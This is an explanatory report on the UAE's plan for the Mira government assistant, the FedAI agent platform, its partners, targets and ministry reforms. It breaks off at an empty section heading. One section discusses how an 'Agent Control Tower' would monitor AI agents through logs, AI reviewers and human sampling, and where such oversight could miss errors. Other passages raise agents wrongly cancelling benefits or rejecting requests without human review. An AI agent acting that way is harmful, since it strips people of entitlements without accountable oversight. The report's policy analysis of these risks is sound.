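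Abu Dhabi and Dubai are also developing their own AI systems. In October 2025 the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2025) announced a new version of TAMM and repeated the emirate's aim of becoming the world's first fully "AI-native" government by 2027, the year Mira is due to start. According to Annahar's *Dubai launches unified AI integration framework to connect government services* (2026), Digital Dubai, the emirate's digital authority, launched a framework in April 2026 to connect Dubai's government services through one smart system. Neither emirate seems to be preparing to hand its services to a federal assistant.

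The emirates could still connect their systems to Mira. Saleh Al Hammouri, an adviser at the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government, told Al Bayan that Mira would make it easier to link federal and local services. He was giving his opinion of the launch, not announcing a policy, but the idea is practical. Mira could pass a request for a Dubai service to Dubai's own system, so people would not need to know which government was responsible. Without such links, anyone who also needs something from their emirate would have to use at least one other interface.

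The plan partly covers schools and hospitals. Sheikh Mohammed's example was a parent with a child at a state school, so a parent at a private school may not get the same service. That would leave out many foreign families, since most of their children attend private schools. An official from Emirates Health Services, a federal body that runs public hospitals and clinics, told Al Bayan that people would use the single interface to reach health services, follow their appointments and complete transactions. Abu Dhabi and Dubai have large public health systems of their own, and private hospitals treat many residents. Mira would need access to those providers' systems to help all patients in the same way.

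It is also uncertain whether the existing apps will close, as the word "exclusive" in Aletihad's headline could imply. Federal apps will most likely continue alongside Mira in 2027, at least until the last services have moved. The government kept its older channels when it moved to phones, and U.ae still sends people to individual entities' websites five years after the 2021 policy included an article on a "unified digital platform". The government has even less reason to close TAMM and DubaiNow, which belong to the emirates.

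### What officials have not disclosed

The AI model or models behind Mira, and their suppliers, remain undisclosed. Gulf News' *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* reports that federal entities will be able to use a range of AI platforms through a single secure access point on FedAI, the government's shared platform. Mira might therefore use one model for conversation and others for particular tasks, or change models as better ones appear. The choice of model will affect how well Mira handles different languages and how often it makes mistakes. Without knowing that choice, outsiders cannot estimate either from the performance of a known product.

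It is also unclear what people will see on their phones. The National called Mira an "app" in a headline, but Sheikh Mohammed described it only as a personal assistant on the phone. It could be a separate app, a new part of an existing one such as UAE Pass, or a contact in a messaging service. The last option has some precedent, since the UAE Government says U-Ask reaches people on platforms they already use. A separate app would be easier for the government to secure, while a messaging service would be more familiar to users but would involve another company in the conversations. None of these options would suit someone without a smartphone.

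The most serious gap concerns which decisions Mira may make alone. The UAE Government says the wider programme enables AI systems to "analyse information, make decisions and carry out authorised tasks". Some decisions are harmless, such as choosing which form to use or which entity to contact first. Others apply a fixed rule, such as checking whether a passport has expired, and software can make them reliably if the records are right. The difficult ones involve judgement or take something away from a person, such as refusing a family's application or stopping a pension.

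Al Hammouri expects employees to keep the complex decisions and exceptional cases while Mira takes over routine work. *Human-centric AI* (2026), an analysis in the Indian magazine The Week, also presents human control over consequential decisions as part of the UAE's approach. It warns that in India, where digital systems already play a major role in welfare, an agent that automatically cancelled benefits or denied pensions could magnify the harm from errors in identifying people. Both accounts are consistent with the guide, which, as Al Bayan and the government describe it, provides for handing cases to employees "when needed". That is weaker than a rule that only a person may refuse an application. Mira could reject a routine request under this provision, and no employee would see the case unless the applicant objected.

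## What platform will the government's AI agents run on?

The federal government wants its AI agents to share one platform, called FedAI. An agent needs an AI model to interpret requests, computers to run the model, connections to government records, and a way for people to check its work. If every ministry bought these separately, the government would pay for the same things many times and have dozens of systems to secure.

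When the Cabinet approved FedAI (the National Integrated Agentic AI Ecosystem) on 25 November, Sheikh Mohammed called it a "unified, secure and sovereign government platform and infrastructure", according to the state news agency's text in Gulf News. FedAI also includes the companies that supply the technology and the way ministries buy from them.

Work on the platform began months earlier. In August the national committee for agentic AI discussed a roadmap for technology and data, Aletihad reported. Omar Al Olama, the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, leads that part of the programme. Sheikh Mansour's ministerial council reviewed FedAI in September, according to Al Bayan. In October the council discussed the results of linking ministries and federal entities to FedAI, according to Emarat Al Youm, so at least part of the platform probably existed before the Cabinet approved it.

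Some of the government's agents are older than the platform. The first four federal agents, launched in May, handle procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, according to *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026). The newsletter Middle East AI News reports that 50 federal entities began 90-day projects in June to build their own agents. Officials have not said whether entities must move these agents to FedAI. Moving an agent could mean rebuilding parts of it, especially if it relies on a model or cloud service that FedAI does not offer.

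### Does Mira run on FedAI?

Mira will probably run on FedAI, but this is an inference. The state news agency covered both in its report of the Cabinet meeting without connecting them. CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* (2026) describes FedAI as "expected to support Mira", but cites no official or document for this.

It is reasonable to infer that Mira will run on FedAI, because Mira is a federal project and FedAI is for federal agents. Building a second secure environment for the government's most visible agent would defeat much of FedAI's purpose. But "support" could also mean that Mira runs on another system and passes requests to ministries' agents on FedAI. The difference matters for oversight because FedAI's rules on hosting and monitoring should cover people's conversations with Mira if it runs there, but otherwise might apply only once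 a ministry's agent receives the request.

If Mira depends on FedAI, the platform has to be ready for public use by March 2027, and a serious fault in the platform could stop Mira and many ministries' agents at the same time.

### The parts of the platform

Officials describe FedAI's computing infrastructure as secure and sovereign, but have not disclosed which data centres it uses, how many chips it has or who operates it. Several of the partner companies run data centres in the UAE, so the government may rent capacity from them instead of building its own.

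Besides giving entities access to a range of AI platforms, FedAI will host open models, Al Bayan reports. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The government could run one in its own data centre without sending data to the developer. Developers of closed models keep the weights private, so a ministry normally has to send each request to computers run by the developer or a cloud company. Even if those computers are in the UAE, the ministry does not control the model.

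The UAE has developed open models, including Falcon, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and Jais, which a G42 company helped to develop. Al Bayan does not specify which models FedAI will host, but describes the platform as an alternative to unregulated use of online tools, such as an employee pasting a citizen's letter into a public chatbot to summarise it. FedAI could make this less common even before ministries have many agents.

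The platform's single access point is the National AI Gateway. Software engineers use "AI gateway" for a checkpoint between agents and models, which can verify who is making a request, remove sensitive data, choose a model and keep a record. Al Bayan describes something closer to a catalogue, where government entities can look through approved suppliers, available solutions, use cases and the requirements for connecting them. These may be two different functions. A catalogue would help ministries buy technology, but it wouldn't let the government control what agents send to the models, as a checkpoint would.

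FedAI will also let entities share solutions, which officials expect to lower costs and speed up projects. For example, one ministry could build an agent that reads scanned certificates, and others could reuse it. A catalogue of reusable agents is likely but unconfirmed, because the published descriptions refer only to "solutions", which could mean finished agents, smaller components or advice. If entities do share agents, a fault in one would affect every entity that uses it, and someone would have to make sure that a change for one ministry did not break the agent for the rest.

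The agents will need access to records too. In April the Cabinet approved a framework for sharing data securely between entities, HiDubai Focus reported. Dubai Media Office says the wider programme relies on "integrated federal data". It isn't clear how FedAI will connect to that data. The government could copy records into a central store, or leave them with each entity and let agents request them through APIs. The second design fits the data exchange that ministries already have, and it would limit the damage from a single breach. But an agent would have to wait whenever one entity's system was down.

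### The first 17 partners

On 27 November Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, the Crown Prince of Dubai and a deputy prime minister, announced the first 17 companies to join FedAI. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that he described the goal as integrating AI into everyday government operations. Al Bayan printed all 17 names that day, although CairoScene wrote two days later that the full list had still not been published. The table groups the companies by their usual business, which is only a guide to what they might supply to FedAI.

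| Type of company | Partners | Usual business |
|---|---|---|
| G42 and its group, Abu Dhabi | G42, Inception42, Presight, Core42 | AI agents, data analysis, cloud computing |
| UAE telecoms and data centre companies | Etisalat, du, Moro Hub | Networks, data centres, cloud services |
| Other UAE AI companies | Arabic.AI, SAAL, Open Innovation | Arabic language models, data analysis, software for managing AI computing |
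| US technology companies | Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Oracle, IBM | Cloud computing, business software, AI models |
| Canadian AI company | Cohere | Language models for organisations |
| Not identified | EDC | Al Bayan gives only the initials |

Arabic.AI is the only partner with a reported role. According to CairoScene, the company says it will provide Arabic-language AI suited to government entities' linguistic, data and infrastructure requirements. That could help agents understand everyday Arabic, as Mira will need to do, but the company did not say it would supply Mira. The announcement does not specify which of the other 16 partners will provide computers, models or advice. Microsoft could plausibly provide all three.

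The list also doesn't fully show which models are on the platform. OpenAI and Anthropic are not partners, but some of the cloud companies on the list sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A separate group of nine technology companies will help train government employees (Ata, 2026, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*).

### The 90 per cent target

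Faisal writes that at least 90 per cent of agentic AI models and systems are to run within secure government infrastructure. The state news agency gives the same figure but lists it among the strategy's aims, alongside targets for staff training and faster operations, so it is better described as a target than a rule. The agency gives no separate deadline for it and mentions no penalty for entities that miss it.

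How strict the target is depends partly on what counts as "secure government infrastructure". The phrase could mean only data centres that the government owns, or also space that it controls in a company's data centre. The broader meaning would make the target much easier to reach, since several partners already offer such space.

The target appears to cover the share of models and systems, not the share of work they do. If federal entities had 200 agents, they could meet the target with 180 inside government infrastructure, even if the other 20 handled most of the public's requests or the most sensitive records. The remaining 10 per cent may simply leave room for closed models that the government cannot host, or for tools that use no personal data. But without a rule about which systems may stay outside, the percentage is a poor measure of how well the government protects its most important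 data.

### The Agent Control Tower

Al Olama has publicly described an "agents control tower" for following the decisions of AI systems. Sky News Arabia's *كيف تراقب الإمارات الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026) reported in mid-October that the UAE had revealed the tower for the first time. The report quotes his view that the country should expand its use of agentic AI while maintaining governance, responsibility and the protection of individuals.

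A minister's public statement is good evidence that the government plans such a tower, but no official text setting out its powers appears to be public. Neither the state news agency's account of FedAI and the strategy nor Al Bayan's report on the partners mentions the tower. The tower could be a government office, software or both.

Faisal gives the most detail but cites no official document. He writes that AI systems and human reviewers continuously audit the tower, a "check-the-checker" arrangement to catch an agent drifting into a bad decision. Read literally, this means the tower monitors the agents while other reviewers monitor the tower, but he may have meant only that the tower uses AI and people to audit the agents. He also places the systems covered by the 90 per cent target under the tower, so it might not monitor agents that run elsewhere. Those agents may need closer monitoring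 because the government has less control over them.

Systems of this kind usually keep a detailed record of each agent's work: the request, the files it opened, the data it sent and the action it took. A second AI system reads the records and flags unusual ones, such as an agent opening the file of someone who has no application in progress. Employees examine the flagged cases. They also need to examine a random sample of the others to estimate how many errors the AI reviewer misses.

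Human reviewers would have to sample cases because checking every one would take too many employees. There were 173 million digital government transactions in 2024, or about 474,000 a day. An employee who spent five minutes on each review could check 96 cases in an eight-hour day. If agents handled half of all transactions, checking every case would take almost 2,500 employees, while checking 1 per cent would take about 25. A small team could therefore provide useful human review, but most decisions would have only an AI reviewer.

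An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent could make the same mistakes. Entities will have access to several models through FedAI, so they could use a different one for the review. A review after an agent has cancelled a permit cannot prevent the harm, so the tower would need the power to pause an agent or to hold certain actions until an employee approves them. Neither Faisal nor Sky News Arabia describes such a power.

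### How much independence does "sovereign" mean?

Officials repeatedly call FedAI sovereign, meaning the UAE will control the systems its government relies on. Controlling the data centres would let the government decide where records stay, who has administrator access and how long to keep logs. With an open model, it could also keep using a version it had tested, even if the developer withdrew that version or went out of business.

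The platform would still depend on foreign suppliers, starting with the chips. US companies, above all Nvidia, design most advanced AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. In 2023 the United States extended its export licence requirements for the most advanced chips to cover the UAE, so expanding a data centre in Abu Dhabi can depend on US approval. If the supply were cut off, the government could keep using the chips it already had, but it would find it harder to add capacity or replace old equipment.

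Losing a closed model could cause trouble much sooner. Its developer can raise the price, retire a version or end the service, and an agent that worked well with one version may behave differently with the next. The government would also depend on regular updates to its cloud software. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require US companies to hand over data they control, even when it is stored abroad. The UAE could reduce this risk by encrypting records with keys that only the government holds, but a model usually has to process the text unencrypted.

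Choosing Emirati companies does not remove these ties. In July G42 announced that Inception42, its company for sovereign agentic AI, would work with Microsoft to speed up the use of agents in the UAE, according to Aletihad's *توظيف وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي في 50% من العمليات الحكومية* (2026). Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. The number of Emirati companies on the partner list is therefore a poor measure of independence, although the government could still control how it uses the resulting systems, and almost every country buys some of its technology abroad. The number also overstates the variety of suppliers, since four of the 17 partners belong to one group.

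The better argument for FedAI's independence is that the government could change suppliers. Al Bayan reports that officials designed the platform to accept new models, and that the gateway will ensure that approved platforms are compatible. A company would then have less power to raise prices or impose terms, because ministries could leave. But leaving may be difficult, because developers write an agent's instructions and tests around a particular model's behaviour, and the agent's connections may use one cloud company's tools. The government could test this by moving a working agent from a foreign closed model to an open one in its own data centre and comparing the error rates. If errors rose sharply, ministries would still depend on the original supplier for that service, even though the platform accepts other models.

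## What must ministries change for one interface to work?

FedAI gives ministries somewhere to run their agents, but Mira also depends on the rules, records and procedures inside each ministry. Suppose a factory owner asks Mira for a customs exemption on imported machinery. If the form still has dozens of fields and a second office still has to approve the request, Mira can make the questions easier to follow, but the owner still has to answer all of them and wait in the same queue.

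### Why the procedures have to change

Software can apply a rule reliably only if the rule is exact. An employee can judge from a file whether an applicant has "sufficient income", but an AI agent needs a figure, a definition of which income counts and a list of exceptions. A language model could interpret the vague version, but it might treat two similar applicants differently, and the ministry would struggle to explain why. Officials seem aware of this. Zawya reported that participants at a June workshop for 50 federal entities discussed criteria for judging whether an operation is ready for agentic AI, including clear and documented procedures, up-to-date data and the level of automation.

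Ministries also have to share their records. In April, the Cabinet approved a data-sharing policy that covers federal and local entities and the private sector, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. So an insurer's data could in principle reach a ministry without going through the applicant. At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a digital records policy, which adds a guide to the government's records and continuous checks on their quality. If one entity has a company's old address and another has the new one, an agent needs a way to determine which to use.

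Once entities share records, they can drop steps that only collect the same information again. Three entities that each ask for a copy of a trade licence could all rely on one electronic check. The Cabinet's April decisions included a code for government services that replaces the entities' separate approaches to simplifying procedures with one federal model. This should make it easier to spot steps that two ministries both require.

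The hardest change is getting one entity to accept another's decision. A customs office can see from a shared record that a factory has a permit, but it may still want to judge for itself whether the machinery qualifies for the exemption. It may have to answer for the lost revenue if the first decision was wrong. The April policies deal with data, and officials do not appear to have published a general rule on when an entity must accept a decision made elsewhere. Without such a rule, Mira could send a request to four entities in seconds and then wait while each repeated the same check.

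### From the April target to the first agents

Sheikh Mohammed announced the 50 per cent target on 23 April 2026, apparently before officials knew which services suited the technology. On 12 May, Al Gergawi told him that the team had begun identifying what a 50 per cent shift would require, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). The survey of government services came after that. The target therefore looks more like a statement of ambition than an estimate of how much government work agents can do.

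Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* describes a governance framework, approved on 18 May, under which each ministry and federal entity forms a team headed by its minister or chief. The team includes the entity's leaders for services, operations, digital transformation and AI. The Cabinet also approved a list of first-phase services in four groups, for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. Sheikh Mohammed spoke of service "bundles", which suggests that the government already planned to combine related services, not just automate them one at a time.

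Two days later, at a retreat in Abu Dhabi, the government launched its first four agents. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* gives their functions:

- The procurement agent supports the teams that buy goods and services for the government.
- The tax auditing agent helps to verify data and review tax files.
- The "customer happiness" agent finds information quickly for employees who deal with the public.
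- The technical support agent manages IT services and helps technicians to fix faults.

These functions are modest compared with the "autonomous execution and decision-making" that Sheikh Mohammed promised in April. As described, the agents mostly help employees, and none takes a request from the public and completes it. The customer happiness agent comes closest to Mira's work, but it works through an employee rather than directly with the customer. The four agents may be useful, but they are weak evidence that the government can run a service like Mira.

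### The 90-day projects and the strategy

The schedule for the 90-day projects that entities began in June was confusing from the start. Each entity had to choose one service or operation and launch it within 90 days, but Zawya lists three phases: exploring the options, designing the new process and planning its implementation. The last phase was to produce requirements and initial plans, not a working service.

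The 90 days ended in early September. On 9 September Sheikh Mansour's ministerial council reviewed the projects ministries had submitted, which were to launch "in the coming phase", according to Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). That wording suggests many had not launched by the deadline, although some may have. The council also discussed the results of the first phase, in which officials surveyed government services, operations and tasks, and set priorities.

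The government also began preparing officials for changes in policy work. On 9 August more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop in Dubai on using AI in strategy, policy, forecasting and measuring government performance. Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026), which carries a state news agency text, gives the workshop's guiding principle as "human leads, AI enables". Officials also discussed how to classify tasks and how to stop entities from duplicating each other's work. Classifying tasks is necessary for Mira too, because someone has to decide which parts of a service an agent may perform and which need an employee.

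The Cabinet approved the full strategy on 25 November, seven months after the target. By then the government had launched agents, started pilot projects and announced Mira. Working in this order let ministries learn from early projects before the rules were final, but some may have to redo work that does not fit the strategy.

### Who directs the programme

Sheikh Mansour's council reviews the policies, legislation and strategies that federal entities submit and makes recommendations to the Cabinet, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council as Ministerial Council*. It also supervises the programmes that expand the use of AI. If a ministry needs a legal change before it can simplify a service, the council can therefore examine both the change and the project that depends on it. In July it discussed proposed amendments on residency and visas,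 government services and government human resources, according to Aletihad's *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development* (2026). The amendments' contents are not public, so it is unclear whether any are for Mira.

Below the council, Al Gergawi's taskforce divides the programme into tracks. These include Bin Taliah's track on services, Al Olama's on technology, and one on internal operations such as procurement, finance and human resources, led by Maryam Al Hammadi, the Secretary General of the Cabinet. Huda Al Hashimi, the deputy minister of Cabinet affairs for strategic affairs, spoke for the strategic track in August. Mira depends on all of these tracks to some degree, but most on those for services and technology.

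The number of people working on the programme is uncertain. Al Gergawi's figure of more than 1,000 people is the closest to a staffing count, but it covers work on government services in general, so some of them may work on Mira only occasionally. In May, The National reported that more than 400 officials were responsible for the strategy. That matches the attendance at the May retreat, which included media officials, so it is probably not a count of full-time staff either.

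### What does "50 per cent" count?

Officials have described the target in several ways. In April it covered "sectors, services, and operations". In June Al Gergawi spoke of federal operations, procedures and services, according to Dubai Eye's *UAE steps up Agentic AI drive for next phase of government transformation*. The terms were operations, services and tasks at the August workshop, and operations, services and procedures in the November strategy. Translation may explain some of the variation, but the terms refer to different units. A single service, such as issuing a factory permit, can involve several procedures and dozens of tasks.

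The result could differ greatly depending on whether services or transactions are counted. Suppose a ministry has 20 services and handles a million transactions a year, with 800,000 in the two busiest services and the rest spread equally across the other 18. Moving ten of the quieter services to agentic AI would cover 50 per cent of services but only about 11 per cent of transactions. Moving just the two busiest would cover 80 per cent of transactions and help far more people, but it would look like a failure if only services were counted, because it would cover just 10 per cent of them.

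It is also unclear how much an agent has to do before a service counts. The agent might only look up information for an employee who does everything else, or it might receive the application, decide and issue the permit. The official English wording has become looser. In April the government wanted agentic AI for autonomous decisions, whereas the strategy, in the state news agency's text in Gulf News, refers to "models supported by Agentic AI". Under the later wording, a service might count even if an employee still makes every decision.

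The target also covers much work the public never sees. Al Hammadi's track includes internal audit, facilities maintenance and legislative affairs. An entity that automated its purchasing and accounts could make good progress towards 50 per cent without improving anything people will ask Mira to do. Progress on the target would therefore be only a rough sign of readiness for Mira.

Under the May framework, each entity's team sets targets and chooses the indicators for evaluating the change. This has some merit, because the tax authority and the health ministry do very different work. But it makes a national total hard to interpret unless the central committee imposes a common method. The officials' survey of services from the first phase could serve as a baseline, but neither the survey nor a formula for the 50 per cent appears to be public.

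### The industry ministry's 15 services

The Ministry of Industry and Advanced Technology is the best-documented example of a ministry changing its procedures. Al Bayan reported on 30 November that the ministry had merged 15 connected services into one process for factory owners and other industrial investors. The services include industrial permits, customs exemptions, halal and conformity certificates, the industrial register, and imports and exports. These 15 are among the 19 services the ministry plans to offer through Mira in March 2027.

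The ministry reports that some transactions now take five minutes instead of five days, and that others are immediate. It says investors used to fill in 275 fields and now fill in none, and that preparing a customs exemption request takes one minute, down from 15. It also estimates that employees save about 14,600 working hours a year.

These gains came from redesigning services as well as from AI. The ministry started to improve its services in 2021, five years before the government set its agentic AI target. It held meetings with customers around the country, redesigned its procedures and cut its requirements. Al Bayan credits the ministry's use of AI in its headline and opening, but also describes the redesign as the root of the change. A week earlier, Al Bayan had attributed the faster transactions and saved hours to merging the 15 services, in an article based mainly on the views of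 Ali bin Sebaa Al Marri, head of the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government.

The table separates what ordinary redesign could have achieved from what AI could have added. The two right-hand columns are inferences, because the ministry has not published results for each stage.

| Reported change | What redesign and ordinary software could do | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| 15 services become one process | All of it, by combining forms and approvals | Help for investors in finding their way through the process |
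| 275 fields fall to zero | Remove duplicate questions and fill in the rest from existing records | Read details from documents such as invoices |
| Some transactions fall from five days to five minutes | Remove approvals and check simple rules automatically | Check documents that employees used to read |
| An exemption request takes one minute to prepare | Fill in the request from the investor's file | Draft the request from a short description |
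| Employees save about 14,600 hours a year | Reduce the number of applications and checks | Take over some of the remaining checks |

Merging and data sharing probably account for most of the improvement. An application that takes five days usually spends most of that time waiting for someone to open it, so removing an approval can save days even if the approval itself took ten minutes. A form can have no fields only if the government already has the answers or no longer needs them, and neither requires an AI agent. AI may have contributed more to the saved hours, especially if employees used to read many certificates and invoices. The ministry could show how much AI contributed by publishing the time each transaction took before the redesign, after it, and after AI was added.

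The results are also narrower than they first appear. The five-minute figure applies to "some" transactions, which may be the simplest, and the zero fields may not apply to every application. Al Bayan reported that the ministry met investors and manufacturers in June to discuss faster processing, unnecessary requirements and clearer conditions, so these were still concerns after five years of work. The participants imagined a process without paper or repeated requests by 2035. The ministry is unlikely to have achieved all of this in the following five months, although it promised to turn their priorities into a 100-day plan.

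The 14,600 hours saved are useful but small for a whole ministry. They equal the work of eight or nine full-time employees, at about 1,700 working hours each per year. The figure is exactly 40 hours a day for 365 days, so the ministry may have multiplied a daily estimate instead of adding up recorded time.

Other ministries may struggle to get similar results. Most of the listed services seem to fall within the industry ministry's own remit, so it could combine many of them without asking another entity to give up a check. Its customers are companies, which tend to have good records and apply repeatedly. Its minister, Sultan Al Jaber, also runs the state oil company ADNOC, which told the May retreat that it uses more than 115 AI agents in its corporate services. A family's residence application, which goes through several federal and local bodies, is harder to simplify than a factory's certificate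 renewal. Still, the case shows that a ministry can remove a great deal of paperwork before Mira starts, and that the work can take years.

### Targets for speed and accuracy

The state news agency's text of 25 November confirms the strategy's main targets, which are to train 80,000 federal employees, cut the time needed for government operations and for developing strategies by at least half, and improve the quality and accuracy of the government's outputs by 90 per cent. The text is an official account of the Cabinet's decision, so there is little doubt that these are the government's targets, but it is less certain what they mean.

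The accuracy target makes little sense if taken literally. If a ministry makes mistakes in five of every 100 documents, its accuracy is 95 per cent and cannot rise by 90 per cent. The target might mean that the ministry should make 90 per cent fewer mistakes, which would be demanding but possible and would leave mistakes in one of every 200 documents. It might also mean that outputs should be 90 per cent accurate, which is below this ministry's current 95 per cent. "Quality" is harder to measure than accuracy, because a policy paper can be free of errors and still give bad advice.

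The time target is clearer, but an average could hide uneven progress. If all of a ministry's transactions took five days and it cut half of them to five minutes, the average time would fall by almost half. The ministry would nearly meet the target, but half of its customers would see no improvement. The target also covers internal work such as writing strategies, so meeting it would not necessarily halve the wait for a permit.

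### Training and jobs

The 80,000 trainees are to include everyone from ministers to new recruits. In May the Cabinet divided them into five categories: leaders, technical staff, specialists, general employees and people who will train others. It also planned a digital platform that adapts lessons to each employee's role and skills. In Al Bayan's *الإمارات تطلق شراكات استراتيجية لتدريب 80 ألف موظف في «الذكاء الاصطناعي»* (2026), Sheikh Mansour said the aim was to empower employees and use AI to raise the government's performance.

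To finish by April 2028, when the two-year programme ends, the government would have to train about 3,500 people a month from the May decision. That is feasible for short online courses but much harder for practical training. ADNOC, for comparison, says it has trained 20,000 employees to build AI models for their own jobs, and that they have produced 3,000 models in active use. Even if a different employee built each model, most of those trained would not have one of their own in use. Many will benefit from a colleague's model, but the number of people trained is a poor measure of how much their work has changed.

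Officials say the programme will change employees' work rather than replace them. Al Gergawi told the June workshop that AI supports employees and helps them finish tasks faster. Al Marri made this argument most fully, in Al Bayan. He expects software to take over routine and repetitive work, leaving employees with tasks that need experience, professional judgement and human contact. The industry ministry says its employees will use the hours they save to develop services and raise productivity.

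This is plausible in the short term, because ministries need experienced people to redesign procedures, correct records and handle the cases that agents cannot. It is less certain once that work is done. The April announcement listed lower operating costs among the programme's aims, and salaries are a large cost in most public services. A government can cut staff without dismissing anyone, for example by not replacing people who leave. Officials do not appear to have either announced job cuts or ruled them out. The proposed amendments on government human resources could affect employees, though the council's July summary gives no details.

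Some jobs may also become harder. If agents handle all the simple applications, employees will spend the whole day on disputes, unusual family circumstances and missing documents. Managers could not reasonably expect them to close as many cases as before. New employees may have fewer chances to learn, because people often gain experience on simple cases before they take on difficult ones.

### Does judging ministers by speed encourage superficial change?

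In April Sheikh Mohammed said that the government would assess ministers, directors general and entities on how well and how fast they adopted the new model, how well they understood the technology, and how skilfully they used it to create new ways of working. In June the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court each promised to convert 75 per cent of their work to AI agents, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*. The government also planned to review entities' progress with AI at its annual meetings from 8 to 10 November, Dubai Media Office reported.

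The government has good reasons to press for speed. Mira needs many entities to be ready at about the same time, and one slow ministry could hold up every service that depends on its records. Departments often resist changes that reduce their control over a process, but a deadline from the Prime Minister is hard to ignore. At the retreat, Al Jaber described ADNOC's experience and named speed of execution, strong leadership and a prepared organisation among the conditions for success.

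But a minister under pressure to show quick progress may choose projects that are easy to count. The ministry could add a chatbot to an existing form and call it an agent, automate a service that hardly anyone uses, or leave a complicated procedure unchanged because simplifying it might take a year of negotiation with other entities. The June criteria could unintentionally encourage this, since operations with clear procedures and good data are the easiest to convert. Starting with them makes sense technically, but the services that cause people the most trouble may have unclear rules and poor records.

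Officials do not seem to have addressed this objection directly, but parts of the programme offer an answer. The April announcement describes a phased rollout that depends on continuous assessment of performance and impact. A government guide that the Cabinet approved the same day calls for feasibility studies and pilots. In June participants proposed selecting operations partly by the number of transactions, the number of people who benefit and the expected effect on quality, cost and satisfaction. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs also created an award for the three best agents, meant to recognise measurable impact. If the assessors apply these standards strictly, an unused chatbot should score badly.

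The weakness is that a minister heads the team that chooses the entity's targets and indicators, and the government then judges the same minister on the speed of adoption. Most ministers will be reluctant to choose an indicator that makes them look slow. An outside body could reduce the problem by using the same few measures for every entity, such as the total time from request to result, the share of requests that succeed at the first attempt and the number of decisions employees later reverse. Al Marri suggested judging Mira in a similar way, by the time it saves, its ease of use, people's trust in it and its effect on productivity and quality of life, as well as by the number of transactions.

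### Which restructuring has the government ordered?

The largest change to the government's structure so far is the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which Sheikh Mohammed announced on 14 June. Dubai Media Office reports that it combines the functions of the government's AI office, the digital government sector of TDRA and the UAE Data Office, with Al Olama as chairman. It will manage the quality and sharing of federal data, set standards and ensure that entities comply with them, so it will be responsible for much of what Mira needs from the ministries.

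The merger is a little smaller than it sounds. *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the Data Office never became fully operational. TDRA will continue to regulate telecoms. The new authority mainly joins a policy office to the team responsible for the federal government's shared digital services, although its mandate is wider than either had.

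The government has ordered its entities to form AI teams, choose services to convert and connect their services to Mira. It has also approved bundles of services, and the industry ministry has shown how a bundle might work. These orders change how ministries operate but leave each ministry in charge of its own area.

Merging ministries would go much further, and the government has not announced any such plan in connection with Mira. The August workshop's themes included "structures and governance", which could eventually lead to ministries being reorganised. But the workshop was about using AI in strategic work, so the phrase may only mean that officials will use AI to analyse government structures. Mira might weaken the case for mergers. Governments sometimes combine departments so that people have fewer offices to deal with, and an assistant that works across departments would provide much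 of the same benefit without a merger.

Closing the ministries' own apps is a more likely consequence. If Mira eventually offers every federal service, each ministry will find it harder to justify paying for an app that does the same thing. But as of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have ordered any closures. The industry ministry speaks of making its services ready to connect to Mira, which it could do while keeping its own website. Ministries also have a reason to keep a second channel, at least at first, because people would still need a way to apply if Mira or FedAI stopped working.

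## How well have comparable government assistants worked?

Mira has no users yet, so nobody can measure how well it works. The evidence is indirect and comes from the AI that UAE ministries already use in some of their services, assistants that other governments have opened to the public, and researchers' tests of AI models on similar work.

Most of this evidence concerns assistants that answer questions, so it is only weak support for Mira, which is meant to complete transactions.

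### The labour ministry's 16 million transactions

The Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation (MoHRE), which handles private-sector work permits and employment contracts, completed about 16 million digital transactions in the first half of 2026, according to Al Bayan's *"الموارد البشرية والتوطين" تنجز 16 مليون معاملة رقمية خلال النصف الأول* (2026). That is about 88,000 a day, so the ministry can run digital services on a large scale.

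The figure is much less informative about AI. The ministry says the transactions went through a smart system "supported by" AI, which could mean that software handled a permit from start to finish or only read one of the documents. The ministry did not give an error rate or say how many decisions employees later reversed.

An earlier count makes the figure harder to interpret. MoHRE (2025) reported more than 18 million "smart transactions" in the first half of 2025, so the total seems to have fallen by about 11 per cent, even though the ministry says use of its digital channels keeps growing. The ministry may have changed what it counts. It may also have removed unnecessary procedures, as the government has told all ministries to do, in which case a lower total would be good news.

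A third figure is closer to what Mira is supposed to do. Gulf News' *UAE labour market transformed by AI* reports that the ministry completed about 13 million transactions "without human intervention" between the start of 2025 and 10 December. If its total transactions continued at the rate of the first half of the year, it handled about 34 million in that period, and software alone completed roughly 38 per cent of them. The estimate is rough because the two counts may use different definitions. The 13 million also combine AI with ordinary automation, and a program that renews a permit when a few fixed conditions hold does not need a language model. Even so, the ministry probably has more experience than any other federal entity of letting software complete transactions.

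The ministry also recorded more than 27 million contacts with customers in the first half of 2026, or about 1.7 per transaction, according to Al Bayan's *"التوطين" تنفذ 27 مليون عملية تواصل رقمية خلال نصف عام عبر "تواصل"* (2026). Mira could reduce that number considerably if many of the contacts were people asking what to do next or where their application was, but the ratio means little if most were messages the ministry sent.

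### The finance ministry's call centre

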